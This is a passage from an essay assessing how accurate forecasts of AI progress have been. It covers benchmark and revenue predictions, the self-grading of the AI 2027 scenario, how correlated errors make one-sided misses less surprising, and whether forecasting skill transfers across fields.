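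Some people also expected a solution too early. In Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023), 87 forecasters together gave a 0.1% chance of a solution before July 2025, and none came. But *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve one in 2025. None did, so McLau's forecast has a Brier penalty of 0.36. A forecast judged only on whether something happens by a deadline gets no credit for being close, even though a solution came only about nine months after McLau's deadline and 28 years before the researchers' median date.

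### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-known forecast to predict faster progress than occurred is the scenario *AI 2027*. Two of its writers graded its first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) by comparing how fast each quantity had moved with its pace in the scenario. They estimated that overall progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they revised this to about 75%. A year of predicted progress takes about 18 months at 65% and 16 months at 75%.

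The overall figure combines very different results. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its market value reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

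The overall figure also depends on how the graders combined the results. When they averaged individual predictions instead of categories, they got 75% or 84%, depending on the kind of average, though they considered this a worse measure. Progress on software time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as their model's central path, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they originally published, which contained an error. The graders made these choices while assessing their own forecasts, but they published every prediction and result so that others can check them.

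Todd rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts he reviewed, even though it predicted faster progress overall than occurred. Its revenue forecast later proved too low, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

Forecasters have also done well on some questions. Around the start of 2025, the survey that Epoch AI analysed asked 421 people to predict the best scores AI would reach by the end of the year.

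| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is an expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

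The first two forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The survey attracted people who expected rapid progress, but even they underestimated revenue by almost half. Many had reasoned that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Respondents also overestimated how worried the public would become.

Epoch AI also compared people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 with people who expected this later. The two groups were about equally accurate on short-range questions, so, as in the 2022 tournament, their scores didn't show whose long-range view was better.

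Older results are mixed too. In an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, forecasters underestimated progress on tests of AI but overestimated growth in computing power, in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, graded 59 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2024 and counted 31 hits, 20 misses and 8 that were partly right. It notes that most of these predictions were about events that rarely happen, so its record should not be compared with a coin flip.

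### Is AI an exception?

In November 2026, Alexander called AI a "forecasting anomaly". He argued that methods that work well in other fields seem to fail for AI, and that the best human and AI forecasters have expected too little progress every year. There is good evidence that the methods work elsewhere. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, although the researchers found systematic bias in some very important areas.

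Alexander also reports that some experts see no anomaly. One reason to take them seriously is that errors in AI forecasts tend to be correlated. If a new training method makes models better at reasoning, scores in mathematics, programming and science all rise, and so does revenue. Twenty forecasts may then be too low because of a single unexpected advance.

Statisticians can calculate how much information correlated forecasts contain. If each pair of *n* errors has correlation *r*, their average is as reliable as the average of

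*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent errors. For 20 forecasts with a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about 2. More forecasts of the same kind hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here. With a correlation of 0.1, the 20 forecasts would be worth about 7.

A long run of errors in one direction is much less surprising if the forecasts are correlated. Suppose each forecast is equally likely to be too low or too high. If 20 forecasts were independent, the chance that all of them would be too low is about one in a million. Now suppose each error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, and that both parts vary equally, which makes the correlation 0.5. All 20 forecasts are too low only if the shared part pushes upward by more than any individual part pushes downward. The shared push must therefore be the largest of 21 quantities that are equally likely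 to be the largest, and the chance of that is one in 21. Nobody has measured the real correlation between AI forecasts, but a few common causes could clearly produce a long run of errors in the same direction.

The timing of a review can also exaggerate the errors. In October 2026, Todd reviewed many forecasts for the end of that year. He could already count a forecast as too low if AI had passed it, but he couldn't yet count one as too high, because AI still had two months to reach it. A review in January will be fairer.

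Neither point fully answers Alexander, who complains that forecasters keep repeating the error. Forecasters who have underestimated AI once should raise their next forecasts until they are as likely to be too high as too low. But the tournament's forecasts on AI tests in 2022 were too low, as were many of LEAP's in 2025, and some of those in spring 2026 were almost overtaken within weeks. If each round counts as one independent test, unbiased forecasters would be too low in all three about one time in eight. The evidence is weaker still because the last two rounds include forecasts for the same year. So there is some reason to suspect a persistent bias, but three rounds are too few to establish one, and the 421 forecasters' results for 2025 suggest that people can avoid it on some questions.

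### What the errors say about transfer

Critics of AI forecasts argue that a good record in one field doesn't justify trust in another, and the results so far give them some support. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had earned their reputations mostly on other subjects, and they predicted the results of AI tests less accurately than the specialists did. In July 2026, Alexander likewise wrote that AI experts, including many people who worry about AI's dangers, had predicted AI's development better than superforecasters had.

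Alexander also gave an example of how easily people can misuse this point. He asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China are to sign a treaty that slows AI development and uses cryptography to verify compliance. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander supports such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably outside the range where the systems are reliable. He admitted that this looked bad, since he had rejected their forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his views. Anyone who doubts that a good forecasting record transfers to such questions should also doubt the forecasts they like.

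Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests of ability, so the record does not support treating the unreliability of AI forecasts as a reason to expect advanced AI later. LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, if it comes this century, which was 24 years away when they answered. If progress turned out to be twice as fast as they expected, the date would be 2038. But the factor of two would have to come from errors about test scores and software tasks. Applying it to AGI would assume that forecasters make the same error about both, which is another case of transfer that nobody has tested.

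Forecasts of AI's abilities may err differently from forecasts of its economic effects. AI's test scores rose faster than most people expected, yet forecasters were right that the economy would change little. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a panel member discussing self-driving cars compared AI to a battery, because its abilities build up quickly but people put them to use more slowly, city by city and rule by rule.

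Politics could also affect the date, and forecasters have a weaker record there. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo. Its technical predictions mostly held up, including the move from chatbots to models that write notes to themselves and then to agents, but its predictions about politics, international relations and culture mostly did not. Nardo expects these forces to increasingly affect AI development, so forecasters who earned their reputations by extending technical trends may do less well from now on.

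More of the 2022 tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the specialists will have given the actual outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given it only 1.09 times the probability that the specialists did, which is far too small a difference to show which group understands the arrival of AGI better.
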